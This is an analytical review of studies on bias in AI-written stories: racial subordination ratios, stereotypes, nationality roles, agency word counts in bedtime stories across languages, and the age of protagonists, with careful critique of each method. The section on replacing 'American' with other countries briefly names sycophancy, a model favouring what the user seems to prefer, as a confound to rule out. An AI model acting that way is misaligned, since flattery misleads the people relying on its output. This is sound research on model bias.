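Some White names were also exceptions. PaLM 2 made Mary subordinate 8,155 times and dominant 1,636 times, and Claude 2.0 made James subordinate 3,759 times and dominant 652 times. Both models seem to reuse certain names for the person who needs help, and some of those names are White. A few such names can greatly change a racial ratio, as they can a group's share of the cast, so the 120 combinations are not independent pieces of evidence. Still, five models from four developers mostly showed the same racial pattern, which would be unlikely if their reuse of names were unrelated to race.

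Some names also count towards a group that many readers would probably not connect them with. Liz counts as Latina because the name has a 79.9% likelihood of being Latine in Florida's voter records. Llama 2 made Liz dominant 161 times and subordinate seven times. Errors like this reduce the measured subordination of Latina characters.

### What a ratio in the hundreds means

Some of the ratios are very large. In Claude 2.0's stories, the median ratio was 1,308.6 for Latino boys and men in classroom settings and 352.2 for Asian women in workplace settings. Shieh and colleagues conclude that minority readers are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to see their group subordinated than portrayed in a representative or empowering way.

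These ratios are so large because the dominant counts are close to zero. Across all three settings, Claude 2.0 made Juan subordinate 1,380 times and dominant once. It made Priya subordinate 306 times and never dominant. When a name never appears in one of the roles, the researchers use Laplace smoothing, which usually adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. With one added, a name with 1,300 struggling students and no stars would get a ratio of 1,301. A single star would cut that ratio roughly in half, to about 650, even though a reader wouldn't notice the difference.

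The difference between the two shares is more stable than their ratio. Maria's share of struggling students exceeds her share of stars by 17.6 percentage points. For Ahmed, the difference is only 0.2 points, even though his smoothed ratio would be 135, compared with Maria's 37. A reader would have to read about 560 classroom stories, on average, to find one struggling Ahmed. The direction of the asymmetry is therefore much better established than its size, and a ratio of 1,000 does not mean that a typical reader sees a thousand struggling students named Juan.

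The smallest groups have no racialized ratio because the models produced almost no distinctively Native American or Pacific Islander names, and almost no distinctively non-White names for non-binary characters. The ratios therefore exclude several of the groups with the strongest evidence of omission.

### What the prompt already supplies

The ratios measure who fills each role when a user requests a star and a struggling student. They cannot show whether models invent hierarchies unprompted. The neutral relationship prompts would be more useful for that question, because they describe two equals, such as friends who learn a hobby together. A researcher could count how often a model makes one friend teach the other anyway. Shieh and colleagues used those stories to measure representation and did not check them for unrequested hierarchies.

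In the classroom and workplace prompts, the power-laden version adds a second character as well as a hierarchy, which makes it harder to compare with the neutral version. Some minority characters may appear simply because the cast is larger.

The relationship prompts avoid this problem, since both versions have two characters. The neutral stories contained 329 Marias among up to 200,000 characters, or about 0.2%. In the power-laden stories, Maria was 2.4% of the subordinate characters and 1.6% of the dominant ones, so the name became much more common in both roles. A preference for a subordinate Maria therefore can't explain all of the increase. The subordination ratio is less open to this objection because it compares two characters in the same stories.

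### Foreigners and saviours

Shieh and colleagues closely read a sample of the stories to see how they portray the characters in the lower role, looking for three stereotypes. The perpetual foreigner is a member of a minority whom others treat as an outsider in their own country. The white saviour is a kind White character who rescues people of colour who seem unable to help themselves. The noble savage is an Indigenous character who is simple, morally pure and stuck in the past.

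In one story by ChatGPT 4, Charlie tutors Ahmed, a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who has trouble with English and engineering. In a PaLM 2 story, John helps Priya, a new employee from India, adjust to American work culture, and she is grateful. Claude 2.0 wrote about Jamal, an unemployed father of three, and Sara, a social worker who finds food for his children. Sara gets the last line, "Helping people is my calling." The story doesn't mention Jamal doing anything to help himself.

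The prompts explain some of this, since a request for a story about a social worker helping a client in need already calls for a helper and someone with a problem. But the prompts do not mention Cairo, India or American work culture, so the characters' foreignness is stronger evidence of a stereotype than their need for rescue.

The sample had only 24 stories, which two of the researchers coded themselves. They initially agreed on 75% of the codes. Most of their disagreements arose because one story could contain several stereotypes, and they reached full agreement after changing the scheme to allow for that. They had also looked for stories with distinctive names or identity terms, so the sample illustrates the stereotypes without showing how common they are. To measure that, a researcher would need to check how often struggling characters named John or Sarah are also foreign, poor or ill.

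Some of the interpretations are debatable. The researchers say one story describes Maria in terms associated with a lack of intelligence, such as "slow", but the word in the story is "slowly", and it describes how she gained confidence. They use Charlie as an example of a white saviour, although in their own data someone with that name has only a 31.3% likelihood of being White.

The researchers also searched all 500,000 stories for keywords to see which roles characters with an explicit identity filled, though the counts are small. "Inuit" appeared 13 times, and in 12 of those cases the character was a sick patient. Characters identified as gay or transgender were subordinate ten times and never dominant, and most had lost their homes after coming out. In 32 stories about money, a non-binary character called Alex always depended on a partner. In money stories about straight couples, the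 man was dominant 66.4% of the time. But Alex was dominant in 24 other relationship stories, so the pattern is less extreme outside the stories about money.

Characters explicitly identified as Native American in the stories were dominant 19 times and subordinate 8 times, which would give a favourable subordination ratio of 0.42. But in 18 of the 19 dominant cases, they were teaching an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers. A group can therefore have a favourable ratio and still appear mostly as a stereotype.

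### An American and somebody else

All 50 power-laden prompts describe the dominant character as "American" but don't specify the other character's nationality, whereas the neutral relationship prompts specify "two American" friends, siblings or partners. A writer given an American star student and a struggling student could reasonably infer that the struggling one comes from somewhere else. The wording may therefore have helped produce characters such as Maria from Mexico and Ahmed from Cairo.

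Two of the researchers who wrote these prompts later joined a study that addresses this problem. For *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a stated foreign nationality, then had a newer model write stories with other countries in the prompt.

A word such as "Mexican" may describe food rather than a character, so searching for nationality words is not enough to identify a character's nationality. In a test on 611 hand-labelled examples, only 59% of the nationalities that such a search assigned to the subordinate character described that character. Nguyen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 200 examples to decide whom each word described, which raised this figure to 98%.

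In the stories, 8,919 subordinate characters but only 145 dominant ones had an identified foreign nationality, a ratio of 61.5. The wording of the prompts produces much of this difference. The prompts made the dominant character American but let the model choose any nationality for the subordinate one. A dominant character was therefore counted only if the story added a foreign background, such as the Italian grandmother who taught Claire to make ravioli. Italy accounted for 42% of the nationalities of dominant characters, and all but two of those stories involved teaching someone to cook Italian food. No dominant character had a stated link to an African country.

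The counts also help test whether the word "American" explains the racial results. The 8,919 subordinate characters with a stated foreign nationality appear in only 3.6% of the power-laden stories, while Maria was subordinate 20,106 times across the three settings. Even if all 8,919 were named Maria, more than 11,000 subordinate Marias would have no stated foreign nationality, compared with 2,258 dominant Marias. Explicit foreignness therefore can't account for most of Maria's asymmetry. The word "American" could still have a subtler effect, since a model may use the name Maria to suggest that a character is not the "American" in the story.

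### Which countries get which roles

None of these prompts fixed the subordinate character's nationality, so comparing foreign nationalities with each other is more informative than comparing them with Americans. Of the subordinate characters with a foreign nationality, 18.4% were Mexican, 12.4% were French and 12.2% were Indian. Although French and Indian characters appeared about equally often, their roles were very different.

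Nguyen and colleagues sorted countries by the roles that their characters filled. The 100 prompts contain 150 possible roles: 50 neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinate. For each country with more than 15 characters, the researchers calculated the share in each role, and they then grouped countries with similar distributions. They measured the variety of roles in each group with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

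where $p_i$ is the share of characters in role $i$. Entropy is 0 if every character has the same role and 7.23 if all 150 roles are equally common. The third column of the table converts it into the number of equally common roles that would give the same entropy, $2^H$.

| Countries | Entropy | Equivalent number of roles | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | 2.75 | 7 | New employee of a software developer (59.3%) |
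| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | 2.90 | 7 | Doctor's patient (57.5%) |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | 2.97 | 8 | Nurse's patient (50.5%) |
| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, UK | 4.27 | 19 | Friend who learns a life skill (19.5%) |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | 4.66 | 25 | Struggling student in a foreign language class (17.7%) |

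A Guatemalan character usually needs medical treatment, while a French character is more likely to learn poker from an American friend. Both roles are subordinate, but the French character is healthy and has a friend. In software stories, the Indian character is almost always the new employee rather than the mentor. The US workforce may explain why so many Indian characters appear in these stories, since 36.4% of US software developers are Asian, but it doesn't explain why they are given the lower role.

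The researchers compare what they call the Global Majority, the 135 members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, with the Global Minority, all other countries. They conclude that Global Minority countries have more varied portrayals. The table supports this only in part. The first three groups have little variety and contain mostly Global Majority countries, but the last group, which has the most variety, also contains mostly Global Majority countries. Pooling several countries also raises entropy if each has a different typical role, so a group's figures don't show how varied any one country's portrayals are.

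Foreign-born characters were rare when the prompt set up no hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues found a character with a stated foreign nationality in 210 of the 250,000 neutral stories, or less than 0.1%. They report 1.8%, which is the share among neutral stories that mention a foreign country, and compare it with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad. Neither the 0.1% nor the 1.8% is really comparable with the population figure, since hundred-word stories rarely mention where anyone was born.

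### Replacing "American" with other countries

In the second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues changed the power-laden prompts to ask for, say, "a star student from Iran". GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 30 stories for each combination of 50 prompts and 195 countries, 292,500 in total. The researchers wanted to rule out sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour whatever the user seems to prefer. If the model were simply favouring the nationality in the prompt, its stories should also show a star student from Iran helping a foreign student.

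When the prompt gave one character's nationality, this model almost never made the other character foreign. Only 172 stories contained a character from a country other than the one in the prompt. Of these, 21 were among the 1,500 stories about the United States, a rate of 1.4%, compared with about 0.05% for all other countries together. The Netherlands had the second most, with six.

The result weakens the objection about the word "American" but doesn't rule it out, because the prompts for the United States still gave a nationality only to the dominant character. Models might also include more foreigners in American stories because the United States has many immigrants, and not because of the label. A better test would keep the American setting and vary the label, giving it to both characters, to neither, or only to the struggling student. The researchers also did not measure the race suggested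 by characters' names in the new stories, so the second part can't show whether Maria would still be the one who struggles.

The change of model is another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it made little difference, because foreign subordinate characters appeared in 1.4% of GPT-4.1 Nano's US stories and 1.8% of the older models' stories. But they calculated the second figure from all 500,000 older stories, half of which were neutral and had no subordinate character. Among the power-laden stories alone, the figure is 3.6%, about two and a half times the rate for GPT-4.1 Nano. The newer model, the different wording ("from the United States" instead of "American") or both may have reduced the number of foreign characters. This doesn't affect the comparison between countries, because the same model wrote all of those stories.

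Although foreign subordinates almost disappeared, the stories still differed in how they described the countries in the prompt. The researchers compared phrases using TF-IDF, a score that is high when a phrase is frequent in one text and rare in others. Distinctive phrases in stories about Global Majority countries included "mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkled", while those in stories about other countries included "final exam", "semester end" and "clear explanations". In a story set in Kabul, an insurance agent works in a marketplace where "insurance was a foreign concept to many".

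The researchers interpret these phrases as suggesting primitiveness and economic backwardness. That reading seems strong for the mango tree, which could simply be local colour. The difference in school vocabulary is harder to dismiss, because the model received the same 15 classroom prompts for every country. Either way, the phrases concern stereotyping rather than who is given the lower role, since the main characters in all of these stories held the dominant role.

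### Why an earlier version found little subordination

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South*, a 2025 workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh), had described subordination in the older stories as "minimal". It examined about 7,300 power-laden stories that mentioned a foreign country, and used the same list of 135 developing countries, which it called the "Global South".

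The later version compares foreigners in the lower role with foreigners in the higher role, whereas the workshop paper compared each country's share of the lower role with its share of the world's population. The workshop paper found 16 countries with more than twice their expected share, including Mexico, Ireland, Guatemala, Afghanistan and Syria. Only seven of the 16 were in the Global South, fewer than expected given the number of such countries, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). By that measure, models did not disproportionately place people from poorer countries in the lower role.

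The same comparison showed that countries in the Global South were more often underrepresented. They made up 85% of the 41 countries that appeared at less than half their expected rate, compared with 65% of all countries, a significant difference (p = 0.005). Citizens of Indonesia or Algeria, for example, are more likely to be left out of these stories than to be shown struggling. The difference was small for countries that never appeared, 68% of which were in the Global South.

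The workshop paper also used a cruder method to find nationalities. The researchers assumed that any foreign country in a power-laden story described the subordinate character, and they reported no dominant characters with an immigrant background, whereas the later method found 145. They also removed many mentions of words such as "French" and "Italian" after a small language model classified all of them as names of languages. This probably explains why France, which came second in the later count, isn't among the workshop paper's five most common countries. Including France would make the list of over-represented countries even less typical of the Global South.

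The cruder method also makes one of the paper's findings on stereotypes doubtful. Of the relationship stories that mentioned China, 17% were about romantic partners, compared with 39% of those that mentioned Britain. The researchers connect this with the stereotype that Asian men are undesirable partners, but they did not separate the characters by gender. About 40% of the stories that mentioned China were about siblings. An American's sibling is unlikely to be a Chinese immigrant, so many of these stories may have involved Chinese food or language lessons but no Chinese character.

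## How much agency matched stories give to different groups

Counting who fills which role doesn't measure how much each character does. A struggling student, for example, can still make bold decisions. Researchers have measured agency by scoring verbs, counting words from lists and training classifiers, and some have combined these measures with matched prompts. Most of this work is about gender.

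### Scoring characters by their verbs

Sap and colleagues call each verb's entry in their lexicon of agency and power a connotation frame. Saying that a man "implored" a tribunal to show mercy implies that he has less power than the tribunal, while "demanded" implies that he has more.

One study scored about 21,000 characters in 772 film scripts and tested whether the scores predicted gender, controlling for how many words each character had. When a character's use of high-agency verbs rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the character was a woman fell by about 61%. For a character with a 35% chance of being a woman, the average in the scripts, that would lower the chance to about 17%. Verbs that give the subject more power also predicted that a character was a man, while low-agency verbs predicted a woman.

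*Riveter* (2023) is a software package that automates this kind of scoring. A parser finds the subject and object of each verb, and a second program identifies the character each pronoun refers to. The package then looks up each verb, scores it as +1, 0 or −1, and adds up the scores for each character.

Here is an invented example with plausible scores: "Elena waited until Mark rescued her from the locked laboratory. Afterwards she did not obey him."

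| Verb | Subject and object | Agency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| waited | Elena | Elena −1 | none |
| rescued | Mark, Elena | Mark +1 | Mark +1, Elena −1 |
| obey | Elena, Mark | Elena −1 | Elena −1, Mark +1 |
| Total | | Elena −2, Mark +1 | Elena −2, Mark +2 |

A method that looks up single verbs scores the last verb wrongly, because it ignores "not" and counts Elena's refusal to obey as submission. If the scores for "obey" had the opposite sign, Elena's agency would be 0 and neither character would have more power overall. But reversing the sign isn't always right, because "She did not rescue him" may only mean that she was somewhere else.

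Pronouns cause errors too. In "Elena told Sara that she had saved the experiment", the software has to match "she" to one of the two women, and a wrong match credits one woman's agency to the other. This step can work well in short texts with one main character. Finkley and colleagues compared such software with their own labels for 200 animal stories and found an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 means no missed or false matches. Matching pronouns is harder in stories with several characters of the same gender.

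Summed scores also tend to be higher for characters who are the subjects of more verbs, because 78% of verbs in the lexicon imply high agency and 73% give the subject more power than the object. Dividing by the number of verbs removes this effect, but then a character who does one decisive thing can score as high as one who acts decisively throughout the story.

### Early evidence from GPT-3, and a classifier

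Lucy and Bamman studied stories that GPT-3 had continued from sentences in published novels. They used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, to identify the stories' topics. To measure power, they compared the words describing each character with words in a lexicon by meaning, so a description could count even if it contained none of the lexicon's words. GPT-3 associated feminine characters more with family and appearance and described them as less powerful than masculine ones. The difference in power remained even when the opening sentence linked the character to a high-power verb, so it did not come only from opening sentences that portrayed characters as weak.

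However, the openings came from different novels, so they differed in much more than gender. GPT-3 was also an early model, so its results are weak evidence of how large any difference is in stories from current chatbots.

A trained classifier can also recognise agency without a word list. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from biographies to stress either initiative and influence or care and support. Two people checked the labels, and the researchers removed ambiguous sentences and used the remaining 3,724 to train and test a classifier. It labelled 91.7% of the test sentences correctly. Matching words against lists was correct for only 46.7%, partly because many sentences contain none of the listed words.

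Measured with this classifier, gender gaps were larger in model-written biographies than in human-written ones, and larger in reference letters written from brief prompts than in those written from detailed biographies.

The classifier would probably be less accurate on stories. Its test sentences were clear examples produced in the same way as its training sentences, and each had to be either agentic or communal. A character in a story can be both, like a heroine who breaks down a door to comfort her brother.

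### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

*Once Upon a Bias* is the largest matched comparison of English-language stories for girls and boys. Each prompt asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words and gave the narrator's role, the country the family came from and the child's gender. The researchers requested five stories for each combination of 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrator roles and two genders. They planned 67,200 stories and had 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

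The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The narrators included mothers, uncles, teachers and family doctors. To compare daughters and sons, the researchers used 62,711 stories from the 6,367 combinations of model, country and narrator that had at least one usable story for each gender.

The researchers counted words from published lists for agency, communion and other categories. A word could count in several categories. They excluded negated words rather than counting them towards the opposite category. The table gives the number of matches per 1,000 words. The percentages come from a model that adjusts for differences between the combinations.

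| Category | Daughters | Sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The percentages start from a log-rate ratio. If $\rho_{sj}$ and $\rho_{dj}$ are the rates of category $j$ in stories for sons and daughters, the ratio is

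$$G_j = \log\left(\frac{\rho_{sj}}{\rho_{dj}}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the rates are equal, and a positive value means the category is more common in stories for sons. For agency, $\log(34.88/32.14)$ is 0.082. Since $e^{0.082} = 1.085$, the agency rate is 8.5% higher in stories for sons.

These pooled rates could be slightly misleading if, for example, a model that uses many agency words produced more usable stories for sons than for daughters. The researchers therefore also fitted a Poisson model, a standard model for counts:

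$$\log \mathbb{E}[C_{kg}] = \log L_{kg} + \alpha_k + \theta x_g$$

Here $C_{kg}$ is the number of matches in stories for gender $g$ in combination $k$, and $L_{kg}$ is the number of words in those stories. Each combination has its own baseline, $\alpha_k$, so the model compares daughters and sons with the same narrator, country and language model. Because $x_g$ is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons, the difference between them is $2\theta$.

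The adjustment changed the results little. The adjusted value for agency was still 0.082, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.075 to 0.089. For communion, it was −0.069, a decrease of 6.7% ($e^{-0.069} = 0.933$).

Subtracting one log ratio from the other shows how the balance between agency and communion changed:

$$0.082 - (-0.069) = 0.151, \qquad e^{0.151} = 1.163$$

The ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. In the unadjusted counts, sons' stories have about 76 agency words for every 100 communion words, and daughters' stories have about 65.

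The large increase for career words is much less reliable. The list has only eight words, which appeared 320 times in all the stories. Based on the rates, about 100 of these were in stories for daughters and 220 in stories for sons. Three models, including GPT-4.1, never used a career word. The confidence interval for the increase is 65% to 174%, so the direction is fairly clear, but the list matches only about one story in 200, which makes it weak evidence about the jobs characters have.

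### Differences between models, narrators and countries

One small Llama model produced too few usable stories for a separate comparison. In all 15 others, the ratio of agency to communion words was higher in stories for sons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The ratio was about 49% higher for sons in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories, but only 2.5% higher in Mistral 7B's, where the confidence interval included zero difference.

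Two models can also have similar shifts for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used almost the same number of agency words for sons and daughters but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about the same number of communion words for both. Reducing agency words in stories for sons would therefore address the cause of the shift in Gemma 3 12B but not in GPT-4.1.

Across models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words with all 12 narrators and all 35 countries. The increase in agency words ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to 16% for families from Iran. These figures describe how models respond to a country's name, not what families from that country are like.

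The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion. It mattered more for words about sociability, which were 11% less common for sons than for daughters when a woman told the story and 18% when a man did.

### What half a word per story amounts to

The totals correspond to an average of about 6.0 agency words per story for a daughter and 6.5 for a son. For communion words, the averages are about 9.2 for a daughter and 8.6 for a son. Parents would not notice differences this small, and a parent who only requests stories for a daughter never sees the versions for a son.

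This difference can easily disappear by chance in a single pair of stories. Suppose the number of agency words in each story follows a Poisson distribution with these averages. If someone picked one story for a daughter and one for a son, the son's story would have more agency words in about 50% of cases, the daughter's in 39%, and they would tie in 11%. Real stories probably vary more, which would make the difference even harder to see.

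Over a year of nightly stories, a daughter's stories would contain about 185 fewer agency words and 230 more communion words than a son's. Across a million stories for each gender, the sons' stories would contain about half a million more agency words. The narrow confidence interval means that the estimate of the average difference is precise, not that the difference is large. Studies of readers would be needed to find out whether an accumulated difference of this size affects children.

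Very different patterns can also produce the same average. Every son's story might contain slightly more agency words, such as "determined", or one in ten might contain five extra because its plot is an adventure. The second pattern would be much easier to notice and perhaps more important. Both agency and communion words appeared in more than 98% of stories for each gender, so models rarely left either out, but this doesn't show which pattern produced the average.

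### Stories in eight languages

Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) created *Biased Tales*, a dataset of children's stories, to study cultural and topical bias. According to a later study's summary, the stories about non-Western children emphasised traditional themes more often than modern ones.

That later study, *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), compared 349,920 stories in eight languages. Each prompt described a parent's nationality, religion and social class and asked for a bedtime story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. Three models, two with eight billion parameters and one with one billion, each wrote five stories for each of the 2,916 combinations in every language.

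The researchers had another model, Qwen3-14B, list the adjectives describing each protagonist, along with settings and cultural references. Unlike a word count over the whole story, this ties the adjectives to the main character. Two annotators checked 800 stories, using translation tools for languages they did not know well, and found that the text fully or partly supported 85.6% of the extracted traits. This figure doesn't account for traits the model missed.

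Ouyang and colleagues compared girls and boys using a log ratio of the same form as the one in *Once Upon a Bias*. In the stories of both larger models, adjectives about warmth and relationships were more common for girls in every language. Llama 3.1 8B used more agency adjectives for boys, especially in Japanese and Spanish, while Qwen3 8B used more adjectives about intellect for boys, especially in Arabic and Russian. Qwen's stories for boys also mentioned forests and rivers more often, while its stories for girls mentioned kitchens and gardens more often.

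Gender differences in a model's English stories were a poor guide to those in some other languages. Qwen's pattern of differences was similar across most pairs of languages, but Llama 3.1 8B's English pattern had little or no similarity to its patterns in several other languages and was partly reversed in some.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had gender differences close to zero. The researchers attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since it repeated generic descriptions for everyone. A model can get a perfect score on such a measure by calling every child "kind" and "curious", even if it has no particular ability to treat girls and boys alike.

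The same small model looked different on a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which was high in Swahili and Russian. This divergence is 0 if the stories for girls and boys use exactly the same adjectives equally often, and it increases with any difference, whatever its direction. Part of the high divergence could be noise, because chance differences in rare words can only increase it, whereas they tend to cancel out in a ratio that can be positive or negative. The Swahili results for both the small model and Llama 3.1 8B are also less certain, because language-detection software recognised only 58.6% and 31.3% of their Swahili stories as Swahili, respectively, which left fewer stories to compare.

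Grammar could also affect the divergence. Llama 3.1 8B's divergence was higher in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Spanish uses "curioso" for a boy and "curiosa" for a girl, so the same description would count as two different words unless the extraction step converted them to a common form. Qwen's divergence was similar in both sets of languages, which suggests that grammar alone doesn't determine the result.

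### Looking for associations without a list

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) had models write stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters, each set in one of 87 places, such as a school. The prompts varied cues to the characters' gender, race or religion. A language model then listed each character's main traits, and the researchers looked for traits that were more common in one group. Unlike word lists, this method can find differences that researchers did not think to look for.

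Their examples include associations between Black characters and successful entrepreneurs, and between Asian characters and difficulty communicating. A list of agency words might catch the first association but could easily miss the second.

Their rule for linking a trait to a group can be misleading, however. The score for trait $Y$ in group $A$ is

$$S(Y,A) = \frac{n_A(Y) - \min_i n_{B_i}(Y)}{N_A}$$

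where $n_A(Y)$ is the number of characters in the group with the trait, $N_A$ is the number of characters in the group, and the minimum is the lowest count in any other group. Pan and colleagues keep a trait if this score is above zero and a statistical test finds that the groups differ. Suppose that, out of 100 characters in each group, "ambitious" describes 50 White, 40 Black and 10 Asian characters. The score for Black characters is 0.3, so the method links them with ambition even though it is more common among White characters. A found association therefore means that a trait is more common in that group than in at least one other, and not necessarily that the group has it most often.

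The two-character stories were overwhelmingly positive, with characters who cooperated and supported each other. To get more varied stories, the researchers added prompts for stories with both good and bad events, or with only conflict and disappointment. Stories from the negative prompts can show which problems a model gives to which group, but not how often it would write about those problems without being asked.

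### A gender signal inside the model

*Once Upon a Bias* also investigated how a model's internal processing leads to different stories. The study used Llama 3.2 3B, which processes text in 28 successive blocks. After each block, the model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the prompt. The study trained a simple classifier to predict the child's gender from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then tested it on countries that were not in its training data. At three of the blocks, the classifier was correct in 99.75% to 100% of cases.

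The prompt states the child's gender, which makes this less surprising. To test whether the information affects the story, the researchers took the hidden state from the end of a prompt for a daughter and put it into the matching prompt for a son, and vice versa. As a control, they changed the state by the same amount in a random direction. If the state at that point caused the difference in wording, the swap should have moved a son's story towards the wording of a daughter's.

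The test covered 96 combinations of country and narrator. Without any changes, stories for sons had 4.83 more agency words and 8.99 fewer communion words per 1,000 than stories for daughters. Swapping the state never had a significantly different effect from the random change in 12 comparisons covering three blocks, two word categories and both directions. The confidence intervals also exclude a shift as large as the original differences, so the swapped state almost certainly doesn't carry the whole effect at these points.

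A likely reason is that the swap changed only the last position in the prompt. While writing the story, the model can still use earlier positions, including the word that gives the child's gender. The researchers also caution that other positions, or information spread over several of them, could be responsible. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a causal role for the gender cue. The matched prompts show that changing the cue changes the stories, but how this happens inside the model remains unknown.

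### Whether readers see what the words measure

Three reviewers read 50 matched pairs of stories from *Once Upon a Bias* and judged on a five-point scale which story in each pair had more agency, communion, ability, and emphasis on family or career. They considered the whole story, including the characters' decisions and relationships. The reviewers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 for every quality except career, which had an alpha of 0.85 but only 13 pairs.

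The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to check whether the pairs with the largest differences in word counts were also those that the reviewers judged most different. The correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Quality | Correlation between word counts and reviewers |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
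| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero. With 50 pairs, the others are uncertain, and the one for agency could be moderate. But the reviewers' agreement shows that readers can judge agency consistently, so vagueness in the concept is unlikely to explain the weak match. A character can take charge of a story by opening a locked gate at night, even if the text uses no word from an agency list. Warmth may be easier to count because stories more often express it directly, with words such as "kind" and "friend".

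Combining the measures worked better than counting agency words alone. The balance between agency and communion words had a correlation of 0.49 with the reviewers' balance. Communion may account for much of this correlation, since the agency counts matched the reviewers' judgements only weakly. The published results don't give the reviewers' average scores, so it's unclear whether the reviewers found more agency in the stories for sons. These averages are the most important missing figures, because the words could differ consistently without readers perceiving a difference.

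The reviewers were three people aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, and parents or children might judge the stories differently. The study also tried a language model, listed as "GPT Astra-6", as a reviewer. It received the same criteria, but its agreement with the human reviewers on the four qualities in the table was low, with a weighted kappa between 0.18 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

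### Whose agency the words describe

A count of agency words over a whole story adds together the words for every character. For example, a bedtime story for a daughter could have Mira bravely build a raft and save her brother from a flood, or it could have her brother do the same for her. Both versions contain the same agency words and get the same score, although the girl listening hears about a heroine who rescues someone in the first and is rescued in the second.

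The prompt also gives the gender of the listener, who may not be the protagonist. A story for a son could be about a girl, a grandmother or a fox. The 8.5% increase could come from heroes being more active, supporting characters being more active, or more of the heroes being boys. If the software resolved the pronouns correctly, verb scores would attribute the raft to the right sibling, but they wouldn't show whether the raft saved anyone. Researchers would have to code the plot to find that out.

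Words for high morality were only 1.7% more common in stories for sons, but words for low morality were 19.0% more common. Perhaps models write boys who behave badly and learn a lesson, or perhaps they give boys more villains to defeat. The word lists can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether a word describes the hero or the villain.

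## Who solves the problem and who is helped

A character with many active verbs may still need someone else to solve her problem. Conversely, a widow who sits at her kitchen table and refuses to sell her house has few active verbs but decides how her story ends. To tell such stories apart, someone has to read each one to the end and record who solved the problem.

### How researchers code a plot

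Researchers start with a codebook, a set of questions with definitions and permitted answers. For example, Collis, Richmond and Van Berkel used published lists of positive and negative portrayals of disability to analyse forty ChatGPT-4 stories about disabled and neurodivergent children.

The wording of a codebook can affect which roles coders assign to a group. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025) defines roles for people in news articles, including the "Victim", who suffers physical or economic harm, and the "Forgotten", whom society ignores. The definition of "Forgotten" mentions refugees, so a coder might give refugees this label because they are refugees, regardless of what happens to them in the text. A codebook for comparing groups should therefore define roles only by what happens in the text.

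Human readers or a language model then answer the questions for every story. Ideally, two coders independently answer them for some of the same stories, because a question that careful readers answer differently can't support a comparison between groups. A statistical test then estimates how easily chance could have produced a difference between groups.

Sojib and colleagues used this approach to study age. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. Each story was "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". Each model answered each prompt three times, which gave 594 stories, 198 for each age condition.

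Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded the stories one at a time. It estimated the protagonist's age and recorded who resolved the central challenge: the protagonist, mainly someone else, or both equally. It also noted whether anyone who gave substantial help was younger, older or about the same age.

### The default protagonist is about 30

When the prompt specified no age, the median protagonist was 30, compared with 23 in the stories for younger adults and 72 in those for older adults. Only 6% of the protagonists whose age the prompt left open were between 40 and 59. Roughly a third of American adults are in that age range, so by the census standard the group's representation ratio would be about 0.2. Of the 198 protagonists, 15 were 60 or older, and Gemini wrote all 15.

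Middle-aged protagonists were still rare when the prompt specified an age. None of the protagonists in the stories for younger adults was between 40 and 59, and only 2% of those in the stories for older adults were. The models treated "younger" as the start of adult life and "older" as retirement.

Sojib and colleagues also calculated where the default age falls between the two specified ones:

$$\text{default position} = \frac{\tilde{a}_N - \tilde{a}_Y}{\tilde{a}_O - \tilde{a}_Y}$$

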